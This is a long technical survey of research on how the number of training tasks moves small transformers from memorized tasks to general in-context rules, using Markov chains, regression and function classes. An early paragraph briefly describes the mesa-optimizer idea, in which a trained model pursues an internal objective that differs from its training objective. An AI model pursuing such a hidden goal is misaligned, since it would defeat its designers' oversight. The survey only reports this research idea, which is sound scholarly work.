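# How the number of training tasks moves transformers from memorized tasks to general rules in Markov chains, modular arithmetic and function classes

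## Two ways to predict a sequence from an unknown task

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and outputs, at every position, a probability for each symbol that could come next. Large language models are transformers, and they are capable of in-context learning, which means adapting to a task from examples in the input without any change to the model's weights. This ability is hard to study in ordinary text because nobody can list the tasks that a large body of text contains. Experimenters therefore choose a fixed number of rules, generate sequences from each rule, train a small transformer on those sequences, and test it on rules they left out.

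In these papers, a task is one such rule, for example a single Markov chain, arithmetic function or decision tree. The task count M, which some papers write as N, K or D, is the number of distinct tasks in the training set. Seen tasks are those in the training set, while unseen tasks come from the same family but are held out of training.

A transformer can do well on tasks seen in training in two ways. It can use the memorizing strategy, storing all M training tasks in its weights and using the context only to identify which one it faces. Or it can use the general strategy, estimating the rule, whatever it is, from the context alone. Which strategy a model learns depends heavily on M, and in several settings the change from one to the other is abrupt.

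Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue their designers' goals, have wanted to know when training teaches a model to memorize answers and when it teaches a general procedure. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued that varied training environments and a bias towards compact solutions both favour general procedures. In some cases, they argued, these also favour a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on an internal objective, which may differ from the training objective. Counting symbols in a sequence is not such a search, so experiments that vary the number of training tasks bear on whether variety produces general procedures but leave open the question of internal objectives.

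### What the network computes

The input is a sequence of tokens. In the simplest experiments, the sequence has length L and each token is one of S states. The network turns each token into a vector. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) uses vectors of 64 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector at each position. The running total is called the residual stream. Later layers can therefore use what earlier layers added, and a group of components that pass information along in this way is called a circuit.

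Attention layers move information between positions. The layer computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for every position up to and including the current one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values. If all the weights are equal, the layer averages over the whole context, which is enough to measure how often each state has occurred. If nearly all the weight falls on the position just before the current one, the layer copies the previous state.

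A feedforward layer, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. It can transform information that attention has gathered from other positions, and its weights are a natural place to store details of the training tasks.

A final linear layer and another softmax convert the last vector into S probabilities. The next-token loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the token that followed. This loss is close to zero when the network confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. The loss has no term that refers to tasks or rewards success on tasks outside the training set.

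The loss has a floor, since the sequences are random. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, split the average loss into two parts. One is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that remains even for an observer who knows the rule. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true next-token probabilities p and the predicted ones q:

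KL(p‖q) = Σⱼ p(j) · log [p(j) / q(j)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Researchers also use it to measure how far a trained model's predictions are from those of a candidate strategy. It is not symmetric, and papers differ in which distribution they put first. Gibson and colleagues put the reference strategy first, while Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, put the model's predictions first, so raw KL values from different papers may not be comparable.

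### Markov chains as tasks

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. A chain with S states is fully described by an S-by-S transition matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j, so every row sums to one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) note in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* that the next state is uncertain even when the full matrix is known, which makes Markov chains more like language than exact input–output functions are.

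To generate a family of chains, experimenters usually draw each row at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. In its flat version, every list of S non-negative numbers that sum to one is equally likely. With two states, the probability of staying in the same state is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Park and colleagues drew a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 matrices on ten states in this way. For each training sequence, they picked one matrix from the set at random and ran the chain for 512 steps. Edelman and colleagues instead drew a new matrix for every sequence, so the number of tasks is unlimited and the model has no fixed set to memorize.

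### One calculation, two priors

Both strategies have an ideal form, and both ideal forms are Bayesian. Start with a prior, meaning a weight for each possible task before any data arrive. Multiply each weight by the probability that the task would have produced the context, rescale the weights to sum to one, and average the tasks' predictions:

P(next | context) = Σ P(task | context) · P(next | task, context)

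Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, define the two predictors by their priors alone. The memorizing predictor places its whole prior on the M training tasks. The general predictor spreads its prior over the family those tasks were drawn from, so the sum over tasks becomes an integral.

For Markov chains, the memorizing predictor weights each stored chain by the product of its transition probabilities along the observed sequence. The general predictor reduces to counting. Suppose the context contains Nᵢ departures from state i, of which cᵢⱼ go to state j. Under a flat Dirichlet prior, the updated distribution over row i is again a Dirichlet, with the observed counts added to its parameters, and its mean is

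(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + S)

This is the add-one bigram estimate, where a bigram is a pair of neighbouring states. It does not use the training chains. A cruder method uses unigram statistics, which record how often each state occurs and ignore the order. Both bigram and unigram statistics can be used for either memorizing or general prediction, which gives four strategies for Markov chains.

These descriptions apply only to a network's outputs. A network's predictions can match the add-one estimate without the network computing the integral, so finding out what it does compute requires examining its circuits separately.

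### A worked example

Suppose there are two training chains on the same two states. One chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.2. The context comes from an unseen chain that stays with probability 0.4. The context contains 20 transitions, 8 stays and 12 switches, with 4 stays and 6 switches from each state.

The 0.9 chain would produce this sequence with probability 0.9⁸ × 0.1¹² ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻¹³, and the 0.2 chain with probability 0.2⁸ × 0.8¹² ≈ 1.76 × 10⁻⁷. With equal priors, the 0.2 chain is therefore about 409,000 times as probable as the 0.9 chain, so the memorizing predictor gives a 0.20 probability of staying, half the true value.

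The add-one estimate uses the 10 departures from the current state, 4 of them stays, and gives (4 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 5/12. Unigram counting gives about 0.5. (Twelve is an even number of switches, so the sequence ends in the state where it began, and that state fills 11 of the 21 positions.)

| Predictor | Probability of staying | KL from the true chain, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | 0.20 | 0.105 |
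| Add-one bigram | 0.417 | 0.0006 |
| Unigram counting | 0.52 | 0.031 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.020 |

The memorizing predictor does worse than a coin toss, even though a mixture with weight 2/7 on the 0.9 chain would predict exactly 0.4, the right answer. Bayes' rule treats the stored chains as rival explanations of the whole sequence, so the weight shifts towards the one that fits better. Ten transitions in the same proportions favour the 0.2 chain by only 639 to 1, but these odds grow with a longer context and bring the prediction closer to 0.2, which is wrong.

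Trained networks behave this way too. Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on documents from 32 topics, each topic a fixed distribution over 64 words. On documents from a new topic, the loss stayed above that of uniform guessing among the 64 words.

### Why new sequences are not enough

A memorizing model stores the set of M training tasks rather than individual sequences, so it can predict new sequences from those tasks well. Park and colleagues generated new sequences at every training step, so their models were unlikely to be trained on the same sequence twice.

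In the two-chain example, suppose a new sequence from the 0.2 chain has 4 stays and 16 switches, split evenly between the two states. The evidence favours the correct chain by roughly 700 billion to 1, so the memorizing predictor gives the correct probability of staying, 0.20, while the add-one estimate gives (2 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.25. The memorizing predictor also needs less data. Three switches in a row already favour the 0.2 chain by 512 to 1. At that point, the add-one estimate is based on only one earlier transition from the current state.

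Gibson and colleagues note that identifying a stored chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating a new one, but the network has to encode every training matrix in its weights. Cagnetta and Christensen give rates for both methods in their topic model. Identifying one of M known topics takes a context of order log M words, after which the remaining error falls exponentially. Estimating an unknown distribution over S words leaves an excess loss of about (S − 1)/(2t) after t words, once t is well above S.

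A standard held-out test, with new samples from the training distribution, cannot detect memorization, because a model that memorized the training tasks scores better on it than one that learned the general rule. Detecting memorization requires testing on unseen tasks. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, therefore compute the error on both the training tasks and newly drawn tasks. They interpret a low error on the training tasks and a high error on the new ones as memorization.

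Even this test barely distinguishes the two predictors when M is very large, because every unseen task is then close to some stored task and the two make nearly the same predictions. A good score on unseen tasks is evidence of a general strategy only if the ideal memorizing predictor would do badly on them.

The term "in-context learning" can mislead because its definition varies. Some authors use it only for the general strategy and call the alternative "in-weights learning". The broader definition also includes a model that uses its context to choose among stored tasks.

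### The threshold in linear regression

Much of the later work on task counts builds on *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Each task in its main experiment was a hidden vector of eight numbers, and the context held up to 16 examples of an input and its noisy dot product with that vector. The memorizing predictor averages the M training vectors, weighted by how well each fits the context. The general predictor is ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a pull towards zero. Up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. As M grew further, it approached ridge regression much faster than the memorizing predictor does. When M was held fixed between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ tasks, adding training sequences made the model less like ridge regression, but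 past a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768) it made the model more like ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. A smaller model had its threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹². The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, a modest increase given that the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, and extra width or depth raised it in the smaller model.

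A general strategy can appear during training and later give way to a memorizing one, a pattern called transient generalization. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on synthetic data that either strategy could handle. In-context learning emerged, and then stored answers replaced it while the training loss kept falling.

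Raventós and colleagues believed that models trained on more tasks than the threshold would not eventually shift to memorizing. They trained the smaller model four times as long, for 2 million steps, and the threshold did not move. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the conclusion. In their regression runs of 100,000 steps, models with 256 or 512 tasks kept getting closer to both predictors, but approached the memorizing one faster. They suspect that with enough training these models would end up closer to the memorizing predictor, but they are extrapolating from the trend and did not observe this shift at those task counts. Under their formula, the time before the shift can also grow without limit as the two predictors become alike.

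Lu and colleagues derived a transition from memorizing to general prediction for linear attention, a simplified layer without the softmax, in a limit where M and the context length grow in proportion to the dimension. Cagnetta and Christensen point out that such a layer cannot represent the memorizing predictor exactly, so this analysis does not capture the later return to memorizing. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves the whole course of training for a one-layer linear-attention model with a finite training set. Every training example in this model has its own task vector, so the number of tasks and the amount of data rise together and their effects cannot be separated.

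## Sparse linear functions and decision trees with a new function in every prompt (2022–2023)

A Markov chain task consists of a sequence to continue. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, used a different format, in which the context is a list of worked examples of a hidden function f:

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x_query

The transformer has to predict f(x_query). In the main experiments, each input x was a list of 20 numbers drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution. The function f came from a function class, a set of functions of the same form. The transformer had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. It made a prediction after every input in the prompt, and training minimized the squared error averaged over all these predictions, so each prompt trained it on contexts of every length.

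For the question of task count, the important design choice is that Garg and colleagues drew a new function for every prompt. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts each, which makes 32 million functions, almost none of them repeated. M was therefore effectively unlimited. The experiments show what a transformer can learn under that condition, and they cannot locate a threshold. (The paper also has a test with a limited pool of functions, for plain linear functions only, which belongs with the later work on limited pools.)

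### How sparsity saves examples

The simplest class is the linear functions, f(x) = w·x, with 20 hidden weights and no noise. Each example gives one equation in 20 unknowns, so with fewer than 20 examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit. The usual least-squares method gives the shortest one, which recovers only the part of w in the span of the inputs so far. Its expected error after k examples is 1 − k/20, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1, and it reaches zero at 20 examples. The transformer followed this curve closely, with an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

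For the sparse class, Garg and colleagues kept three randomly chosen weights and set the other 17 to zero. Least squares ignores this and still needs 20 examples. Lasso, a standard method for sparse problems, minimizes

(1/2k) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + α · Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where yᵢ is the output for xᵢ. The second term penalizes the absolute size of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero, so Lasso favours explanations that use few coordinates. After ten examples its error was 0.08, and the transformer's was 0.09. Least squares would be expected to score 0.50.

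Nothing in the prompt mentions sparsity. A network that had learned a general method for linear functions would have done about as badly as least squares, so the result suggests that the network learned during training that all functions in the class are sparse. It may not be running Lasso, though, because Lasso works by repeated small adjustments and the transformer produces its answer in one pass.

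An exhaustive search would need fewer examples than Lasso. With four noiseless examples, it could try every possible set of three positions for the nonzero weights, and almost surely only one set would fit, which would determine the weights exactly. After five examples, Lasso still had an error of 0.62 and the transformer 0.58, so the transformer matched Lasso at that point but was far from the ideal Bayesian predictor for this class.

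Tests on unusual prompts also suggest that the method is general within limits. The network trained on ordinary linear functions still did well when all the example inputs shared one pattern of signs and the query had another, a test that a method that looks up the most similar example would have failed. But when Garg and colleagues multiplied the inputs by three, the network's error with 40 examples rose to 0.58, while least squares would have been unaffected.

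### Decision trees and small neural networks

A decision tree of depth 4 applies four yes-or-no tests to an input, then outputs the value stored at the end point, or leaf, that the input reaches. A full tree has 15 tests and 16 leaves. Garg and colleagues used tests that check whether a randomly chosen coordinate is positive, and they drew the leaf values from a Gaussian.

Garg and colleagues compared the transformer with two standard methods. Greedy tree learning picks the question that best separates high outputs from low ones, splits the examples, and repeats this on each part. Boosting, here with XGBoost, adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Since the true trees use only the signs of the coordinates, the researchers also gave both methods the signs directly, which improved both methods considerably.

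The last class was two-layer neural networks with 100 hidden ReLU units, each of which outputs max(0, z) for a weighted sum z of the inputs. The baseline was a network of the same shape, trained by gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

| Class | Examples | Transformer error | Baseline errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-sparse linear | 5 | 0.58 | Lasso 0.62, least squares 0.75 (expected) |
| 3-sparse linear | 10 | 0.09 | Lasso 0.08, least squares 0.50 (expected) |
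| Depth-4 trees | 100 | 0.12 | Greedy 0.80, boosting 0.62 |
| Depth-4 trees, signs given to baselines | 100 | 0.12 | Greedy 0.50, boosting 0.31 |
| ReLU networks | 100 | 0.17 | Trained network 0.17 |

The tree result is the most striking, but the comparison favors the transformer. Random leaf values are a bad case for greedy learning, because the top question splits the leaves into two groups of eight whose averages are usually close. Knowing its answer removes only about a fifteenth of the variance on average, which is a weak signal to find with 100 examples and 20 candidate coordinates. The transformer had also trained on millions of trees from this same distribution, while greedy learning and boosting are general-purpose methods. Garg and colleagues limit their claim to this distribution of prompts and note that the best efficient algorithm for it is unknown.

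The results also hold for transformers in which every position in the context can attend to every other, rather than only to earlier ones as in the usual design. *ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) trained such models on all four classes. They did better than standard models on linear and sparse linear functions and about equally well on trees and ReLU networks, but needed much more computation.

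### What counts as a different task

Whether every prompt in the sparse experiment has a new task depends on whether a task is a weight vector or a support, the set of positions with nonzero weights. There are infinitely many possible weight vectors, and every one used in testing was new. But three nonzero weights out of 20 allow only 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 supports, so M was 1,140 if each support counts as a task, and each appeared about 28,000 times in training. The experiment therefore shows generalization to new weights on supports used in training, but leaves open whether the network could handle a new support.

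This also affects the evidence against memorization. For ordinary linear functions, Garg and colleagues found that a model that always picked the best of the 32 million weight vectors from training would have an error of about 0.22, while the trained transformer's error was below 0.001. The same argument would fail for sparse functions, because each support has some 28,000 training vectors, and one of them is typically close enough to the test function to give an error below 0.01. Memorization is still unlikely, because a network with 9.5 million parameters could hardly store 32 million vectors that each appeared only once in training.

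There are 20¹⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁹) ways to assign coordinates to the 15 questions in a decision tree. Training covered a tiny fraction of the possible structures, even allowing for different assignments that produce the same function. The tree experiment therefore gives better evidence than the sparse linear experiment that a transformer can work out an unfamiliar discrete structure from examples.

However, training on many or all of the possible tasks does not guarantee success. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, used the same format, again with a new function for each prompt, but with bits as inputs and 0 or 1 as the output. On conjunctions over 28 variables, such as "bit 2 is on, bit 6 is off and bit 7 is on", transformers reached 100% accuracy after 70 examples. They reached about 95% on formulas that join three such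 clauses and 91.5% on majority votes over a subset of the bits.

The transformers failed on parities. A parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of certain bits are on. With three relevant bits out of 20, accuracy after 140 examples was 49%, no better than guessing. There are 1,140 such functions, one for each choice of three positions, and the sparse linear problem has the same number of possible supports. But in the linear problem each relevant coordinate is correlated with the output on its own, whereas in a parity no single bit or pair of bits carries any information about the output, so finding only one or two of the relevant positions doesn't improve the network's predictions.

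A shortage of tasks doesn't explain the transformer's failure on parities, because it also fails in a smaller case. With two relevant bits out of ten, there are only 45 parities, so training covers all of them many times, and a model could solve the problem by memorizing them. The transformer scored 54%, while an ordinary feedforward network trained on the examples in the prompt scored 100%. Task count is therefore only one of the factors that matter, and some rules are hard for gradient descent to find at any M. A later paper on combining skills, *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025), addresses this failure.

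Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained transformers on prompts that began with a teaching sequence, a short list of examples that only one function in the class can fit. The transformers predicted perfectly after such a sequence, even on sparse parities. For conjunctions, a model trained only on random examples could not use a teaching sequence, and a model trained only with teaching sequences did poorly on prompts that lacked one. A model trained on both kinds of prompt did nearly as well as possible on each.

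### Training on several classes at once

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) asked whether one network can learn several function classes and select the right one from the context. They used the same architecture and trained on about a billion prompts. In one run, half the functions were linear with all 20 weights nonzero, and the other half were linear with only two nonzero weights.

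The resulting model did about as well on each class as a model trained on that class alone, and its small extra errors disappeared quickly as the context grew. The models trained on a single class did badly on the other one. Models with 0.2 and 1.2 million parameters were clearly worse than the 9.5-million-parameter one on the sparse functions.

Yadlowsky and colleagues describe this as model selection, but one of their results suggests that the selection is less clear-cut. On functions with about four nonzero weights, which fall between the two training classes, the mixed model's predictions matched neither specialist. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, offer an explanation that needs no separate selection step. The ideal Bayesian prediction for a mixture is a weighted average, as in the two-chain example, but over whole classes instead of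 stored chains. Each class's prior is its share of the training data. When the evidence clearly favors one class, its weight approaches 1 and the average looks like a selection.

Panwar and colleagues tested the Bayesian account on two classes of linear functions that differed in one weight, fixed at 3 in one class and −3 in the other. The exact Bayesian answer is easy to compute in this case, and the transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the Bayesian answer. The weights they inferred from its predictions also closely matched the Bayesian weights at every context length. Their models also learned mixtures that included sparse functions, neural networks and decision trees, and performed as well as models trained on one class. The exact answer for these mixtures often takes too much computation to find, so these results support the Bayesian account less directly.

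### A new function and a new class

All the successes so far involve new functions from a class seen in training, such as a linear function with unfamiliar weights. A function belongs to a new class if no choice of parameters in the training classes can produce it. Yadlowsky and colleagues found that their models failed on new classes, even ones built from familiar parts. A model trained on straight lines and sine waves fitted either one well, but when given examples of a weighted sum of the two, it made erratic predictions unless one dominated. A model also failed on sine waves with frequencies far outside the range common in training.

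This is unsurprising in Bayesian terms, because the training data had no noise. Given enough examples, a sum of a line and a wave has probability zero under both classes, so neither class can receive any weight in the Bayesian average. Training also never penalized the network for its predictions in such cases.

Garg and colleagues found that their model trained on ReLU networks could also learn linear functions, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples. But ReLU networks already include linear functions, so this is only an apparent exception. Two hidden units can represent any linear function, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. The transformer also learned these functions slowly, at about the rate of a ReLU network trained on the same examples, whereas least squares needs only 20 examples.

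Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, found the same pattern more widely. They trained separate transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions and ReLU networks, and tested each on the other classes. With enough examples in the prompt, each transformer's error approached that of a model from its training class fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. A transformer trained on linear functions, for example, handled quadratic data much as a linear fit would, including the spike in error when the number of examples equals the number of dimensions. Adding more training functions from the same class did not help with the other classes.

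Adding classes can help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a model on scaled versions of five waves: sin x, cos x, sin 2x, cos 2x and sin 3x. In a second model they replaced sin 3x with sums of sin x and sin 2x, keeping the amount of training data the same. On six kinds of sum that neither model had trained on, the average squared error after 30 or more examples was about 0.051 for the first model and 0.0017 for the second. One kind of sum was thus enough to improve most of the others, though sums of sin x and cos x came out slightly worse. Products of waves needed more: going from no products in training to one and then four kinds cut the average error from 0.021 to 0.007 and then 0.003. (These averages include the products used in training.)

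Panwar and colleagues varied the number of classes, and their result qualifies the failures that Yadlowsky and colleagues found with one or two classes. Ten inputs give 55 products of two coordinates, squares included. Each class used a fixed set of ten of these products with freely drawn weights, so about 29 billion classes were possible. They trained models on between 10 and 5,000 of them. Models trained on 10 classes did badly on unseen sets of products. As the number of classes grew, accuracy on unseen sets approached that of Lasso applied to all 55 products, while accuracy on the training classes fell until the models did equally well on both. In some runs, the ability to handle unseen classes appeared during training and then faded, another case of transient generalization.

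Unlike the sparse linear experiment, this one tests the model on new supports. It also shows that whether a test involves a new function or a new class depends on how the class is described. Each unseen set of products is a new class relative to the training sets, but all of them belong to the larger class of quadratic functions, and a model that has learned a sparse method for that larger class does not need to have seen the particular set. The spread of the training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that a wider spread of linear functions moved transformers from a solution that worked only near the training tasks to one that covered the whole space.

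## From counting states to counting transitions in Markov chain models (2024)

A transformer with no fixed set of tasks to memorize can still learn more than one general method, and it may learn a crude one before a better one. Edelman and colleagues showed this with Markov chains that were new for every training sequence. Their transformers learned unigram counting, which ignores the order of the states, before they learned bigram counting.

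Most of the chains had two or three states, and each sequence was 100 states long. Edelman and colleagues drew each row of the transition matrix from the flat Dirichlet distribution. They drew the first state from the chain's stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time the chain spends in each state. The network had two attention layers, no feedforward layers and vectors of 16 numbers. Its attention scores could depend on how far back a position lay. They trained it with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient.

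### Three stages of training

At the start of training, the network gave every state about the same probability. The loss then fell quickly to the level of unigram counting and stayed near it for a long time, before falling quickly again to near that of the ideal bigram predictor.

Edelman and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions and those of each method, because matching the loss of unigram counting does not prove that the network was counting unigrams. On the plateau, the predictions were much closer to unigram counting. Around the second fall in the loss, they moved away from unigram counting and towards bigram counting. Ten networks with different random seeds all went through these stages, though the loss fell at somewhat different times.

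For two-state chains and a very long context, the average loss is 0.69 nats for uniform guessing, 0.56 for unigram counting and 0.48 for bigram counting. Unigram counting is a good first step because it achieves about 60% of the possible improvement and requires only one attention layer that averages over the context.

One-layer transformers never did notably better than unigram counting on this task, even when Edelman and colleagues trained them eight times as long and added feedforward layers. On chains with more than three states, two-layer networks went through the same stages, but the unigram stage showed up clearly only with longer sequences (200 states long).

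### The statistical induction head on a short sequence

Bigram counting takes two layers because it depends on pairs of adjacent positions. To predict what follows state A, the network has to find the positions just after each earlier A. At first, the vector at each position describes only the state at that position, so an attention layer that searches for A finds the As and not the states that follow them.

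Edelman and colleagues proved that two attention layers with one head each can solve this problem. Take three states and the sequence B A C A B A C B A, where the task is to predict what follows the final A. The first layer puts all its attention on the previous position and adds a copy of the state there to the vector at the present one. The second layer compares the current state, A, with these copies:

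| Position | State | Copied previous state | Second-layer weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | none | 0 |
| 2 | A | B | 0 |
| 3 | C | A | 1/3 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 |
| 5 | B | A | 1/3 |
| 6 | A | B | 0 |
| 7 | C | A | 1/3 |
| 8 | B | C | 0 |
| 9 | A | B | 0 |

Three positions hold a copied A, and the second layer averages the states at those positions (C, B and C). This gives a prediction of 2/3 for C, 1/3 for B and 0 for A. Unigram counting would give 4/9 for A, 3/9 for B and 2/9 for C, making C the least likely state instead of the most likely, as in bigram counting.

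The trained networks had this attention pattern. Attention started uniform in both layers, but by the end of training the first layer attended to the previous position and the second to the positions that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Edelman and colleagues call the circuit a statistical induction head, after the induction heads that earlier researchers had found in language models. Those heads raise the probability of the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The statistical version averages over all earlier occurrences, so it estimates probabilities.

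The circuit's output in the example is not quite the ideal prediction, because it gives A a probability of zero after only three observations. The loss would be infinite if A came next. The add-one estimate gives 1/2 for C, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for A. Later work, described at the end of this section, explains how attention can produce something close to this estimate.

### Evidence that unigram counting delays bigram counting

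The plateau could either help the model learn bigram counting or delay it. Edelman and colleagues tested this by varying the distribution of training chains within a family of two-state chains. At one extreme of the family, the two rows of the transition matrix are nearly equal, so the next state hardly depends on the current one and unigram counting is close to ideal. At the other, the rows nearly mirror each other, so both states have about the same probability of repeating. Such a chain spends about half its time in each state, so unigram counting does little better than random guessing.

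Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on several distributions from this family and tested all of them on the original flat distribution. The transformers trained on mirrored chains learned much faster and without a long plateau, even though the test chains were of a different kind. The researchers conclude that the unigram solution may delay the bigram one.

Mirrored chains make unigram counting useless, but they also increase the advantage of bigram counting. In exactly mirrored chains, bigram counting has a long-run loss 0.19 nats below that of unigram counting, compared with 0.08 nats under the flat distribution. Part of the speed-up may therefore come from this larger advantage rather than from the absence of a distracting solution.

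Edelman and colleagues support their interpretation with a calculation in a simpler model without softmax, where a list of positional weights replaces the first layer and a matrix that compares states replaces the second. For two states, with all weights equal at the start, the first step of gradient descent strengthens the match between a state and itself about four times as much as the match between different states, so the second layer begins to move towards the right solution at once. The positional weights take longer because their first step favors the current position over the previous one. If the matrix is still nearly uniform, the model then counts unigrams. The previous position gains the most weight only at the second step, when the second layer has begun to match equal states. With mirrored chains, the strong early preference for the current position disappears.

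This account explains why learning might pass through unigram counting, but it doesn't fully explain the long plateau, because the simple model spent little or no time on a plateau when Edelman and colleagues trained it. Their evidence that the second layer learns first was also less clear in the transformers.

A more surprising prediction was more accurate. According to the calculation, the first layer should briefly favor all odd distances, attending to the states one, three and five steps back, although only the state one step back is useful in the end. The transformers showed this pattern shortly before the second fall in the loss. In a two-state chain, the correlation between states r steps apart is λʳ, where λ is the correlation between neighbors. If the first layer copies the state three steps back, the second layer's predictions reflect λ³, which has the same sign as λ, so it points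 in the right direction. Copying the state two steps back gives λ², which is positive even when neighboring states tend to differ.

### Two parameters and a nearly flat region

In 2026, Gibson and colleagues explained the sudden step more fully. They simplified a two-layer transformer until they could calculate how it would train. Each state has its own coordinate, each layer writes its output to separate coordinates, and there are no feedforward layers. Since the Dirichlet distribution treats all states alike, whole weight matrices reduce to single numbers. Eight independent parameters remain, plus a list of positional biases for each layer. The model's output is a weighted mixture of four predictions: the current state repeated, the first layer's average, the second layer's average of states, and the second layer's average of the first layer's averages.

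They trained this model on ten-state chains and computed the loss only for the state after the end of each sequence. It went through the same plateau and sharp fall as a full transformer. Most of the attention parameters stayed at zero, and two of them accounted for nearly all of the change:

- δ is the strength of previous-state attention. In the first layer, the previous position gets e^δ times the weight of any other position.
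- β is the strength of content matching. In the second layer, a position's score is β times the share of its first-layer attention that fell on states equal to the current one.

When both are zero, both layers average over the whole context and the model counts unigrams. When both are very large, the first layer copies the previous state exactly and the second attends only to exact matches, as in the table above.

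At the start of training, the mixture also puts some weight on repeating the current state. This is a poor prediction on average, and gradient descent quickly removes its weight. The other three predictions are all unigram counts at this point, so each has a weight of about one third.

The loss is nearly flat around this solution because each parameter depends on the other to be useful. Copying the previous state helps little if the second layer doesn't use the copy, and matching helps little if the first layer only mixes the whole context together. A rough calculation, which replaces sums over the context with their long-run averages, gives a loss that depends only on the product βδ. This loss has zero slope at the starting point and falls equally whether both parameters become positive or both become negative, so the calculation doesn't explain why networks reliably end up with an induction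 head.

### Two small biases

Gibson and colleagues found that the rough calculation leaves out two small terms. With the mixture weights at one third, the loss near the unigram solution is approximately

loss ≈ unigram loss − (I · log L / 3L) · β(1 + δ) − (F₁ / 3L) · δ

Both I and F₁ are positive, so the loss slopes gently down towards positive β and positive δ, where the induction head lies.

F₁ measures a short-range bias. Averaged over the random chains, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to equal the state just before the current one. For S states and a Dirichlet parameter a, with a = 1 for the flat distribution,

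F₁ = (S − 1) / (S²a + S)

which is about 0.08 for S = 10 and a = 1. To derive it, add up over all states the probability of being back in the same state two steps later, and subtract one, which is what the sum would be if the chain forgot its past in two steps. Returning by way of a different state contributes (S − 1)/S on average, since the two rows involved are independent. Staying put twice contributes (a + 1)/(Sa + 1). For ten states, the total is 0.90 + 0.18 − 1 ≈ 0.08. If the chain always stayed put with probability 1/10, the second part would be 0.10, so the whole bias comes from the fact that some states in some chains are much more likely than others to repeat.

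Because of this bias, the first layer's average predicts slightly better when it gives extra weight to the previous position, so δ begins to grow. This moves δ in the right direction, but for a reason that has almost nothing to do with bigram counting. The first layer's average plays no direct part in the finished induction head's prediction.

The other bias acts on β. Suppose state C often follows the current state, A. While the first layer is still averaging over everything up to each position, its average at an occurrence of C contains slightly more As than usual, because an A probably came just before. A second layer that matches on A therefore gives slightly more weight to the Cs, which improves the prediction. The excess at position i is about 1/i, which adds up to roughly log L over the sequence. The constant I measures how strongly the next state depends on the current one.

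On the plateau, β and δ thus grow at nearly constant rates of about I · log L / 3L and F₁ / 3L per unit of training time. The loss hardly changes while they are small. Once they are around 1, the exponentials in the softmax amplify each further increase, and the loss drops steeply. In this account, the circuit develops steadily before the loss falls. Content matching grows faster than previous-state attention, which agrees with the order that Edelman and colleagues derived from their simpler model.

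### Tests of the theory and where it fails

The first test removed the short-range bias. After generating each sequence, Gibson and colleagues redrew its second-to-last state at random, which destroys the correlation behind F₁ but leaves the longer-range statistics intact. The theory predicts that β will still grow in proportion to training time t. Previous-state attention can now grow only through its product with β, so it should grow as t² instead of t. Both predictions held in the reduced model.

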